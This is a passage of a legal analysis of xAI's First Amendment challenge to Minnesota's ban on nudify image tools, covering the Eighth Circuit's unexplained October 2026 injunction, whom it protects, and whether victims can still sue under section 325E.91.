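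xAI had told the court that it would suspend features for Minnesota users because it feared fines, according to MPR News (2026). The state called this a financial loss that damages could make good. That is doubtful, because states are generally immune from damages claims in federal court, and the Eighth Circuit held in 1996 that losses a company cannot recover can be irreparable.

The state made a stronger argument that a free-speech claim does not by itself prove irreparable harm. In *Maixner v. Eidsness* (2026), the Eighth Circuit reversed an injunction because the lower court had presumed such harm without examining it.

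Before going to the appeals court, xAI asked Judge Frank to block the law until the appeal was over. Miller (2026), a reporter for the legal news service MLex, wrote that Frank refused for the same reasons as before.

### The Eighth Circuit's order

Judge Frank had refused to grant an injunction for the duration of xAI's appeal, but the Eighth Circuit granted one on October 2 in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons. In its appeal, xAI had disputed that it delayed, MPR News reported. The state had urged the court to leave the law in force.

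The result is surprising because in February the same court had ruled for Minnesota in a similar dispute. According to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026), the Eighth Circuit refused to block the state's 2023 law on political deepfakes because Mary Franson, a Republican state representative and one of the challengers, had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction. Judge Frank cited the lower court's decision in that case, *Kohls v. Ellison*, when he denied xAI's first request.

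xAI's delay was much shorter. It sued 81 days after Walz signed the law and before the law took effect, so the appeals judges may not have held the delay against it. They may also have given more weight to the size of the penalties. TechSpot notes that xAI itself raised the prospect of a $50 billion total.

Courts normally consider the challenger's chance of winning before they grant an injunction during an appeal, so the judges probably thought xAI had a serious First Amendment case. This is an inference, because they did not explain their order, and the judges who decide the appeal may disagree.

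The appeal concerns whether Judge Frank was right to refuse the preliminary injunction. The Eighth Circuit could agree with him because of the delay, without reaching the free-speech arguments. It could also find that xAI deserves an injunction, or tell him to consider the First Amendment first. None of these outcomes would finally decide whether the law is constitutional. The district court put the state's separate request to dismiss the case on hold on September 1, according to AI Challenge Watch. After the October order, the state said it would keep defending the law, Bot Mutiny reported.

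### Whom the order protects

The order probably protects only xAI, although news reports describe the law as blocked or on hold, which suggests that no provider has to obey it for now. xAI's motion in the district court asked the judge to bar enforcement "against xAI", and courts seldom grant more than a party requests. The Supreme Court also ruled in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) that federal courts probably lack the power to issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs need, and xAI needs only an order that stops the state from enforcing the law against it. The wording of the order could show otherwise, but MPR News does not quote it.

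If this reading is right, Ellison can still seek penalties from a dedicated nudify app. He may prefer to wait, because any company he sues could raise xAI's arguments, and a ruling in the appeal could help or hurt his case. An operator who assumes the ban is suspended for everyone is taking a considerable risk.

The injunction probably doesn't affect victims' lawsuits, because it binds only Ellison, his staff and people acting with him. A company would also have difficulty blocking such lawsuits in advance, because in 2021 the Supreme Court refused to let Texas abortion clinics stop private lawsuits by suing the state's judges and court clerks.

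A victim could therefore sue xAI itself under section 325E.91. The company would argue that the law is unconstitutional, and a state judge would have to either decide that question or pause the case until the Eighth Circuit ruled. A pause would be more likely if xAI moved the case to federal court.

The injunction also may not permanently protect xAI from liability for what Grok does while the order is in force. If the company restores its full image-editing features in Minnesota and the state later wins, Ellison might seek penalties for fakes that users made in the meantime. In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), the Supreme Court left open whether a state can punish people for what they did under an injunction that a court later lifts. xAI therefore has good reason to keep its restrictions in Minnesota until the case is over.
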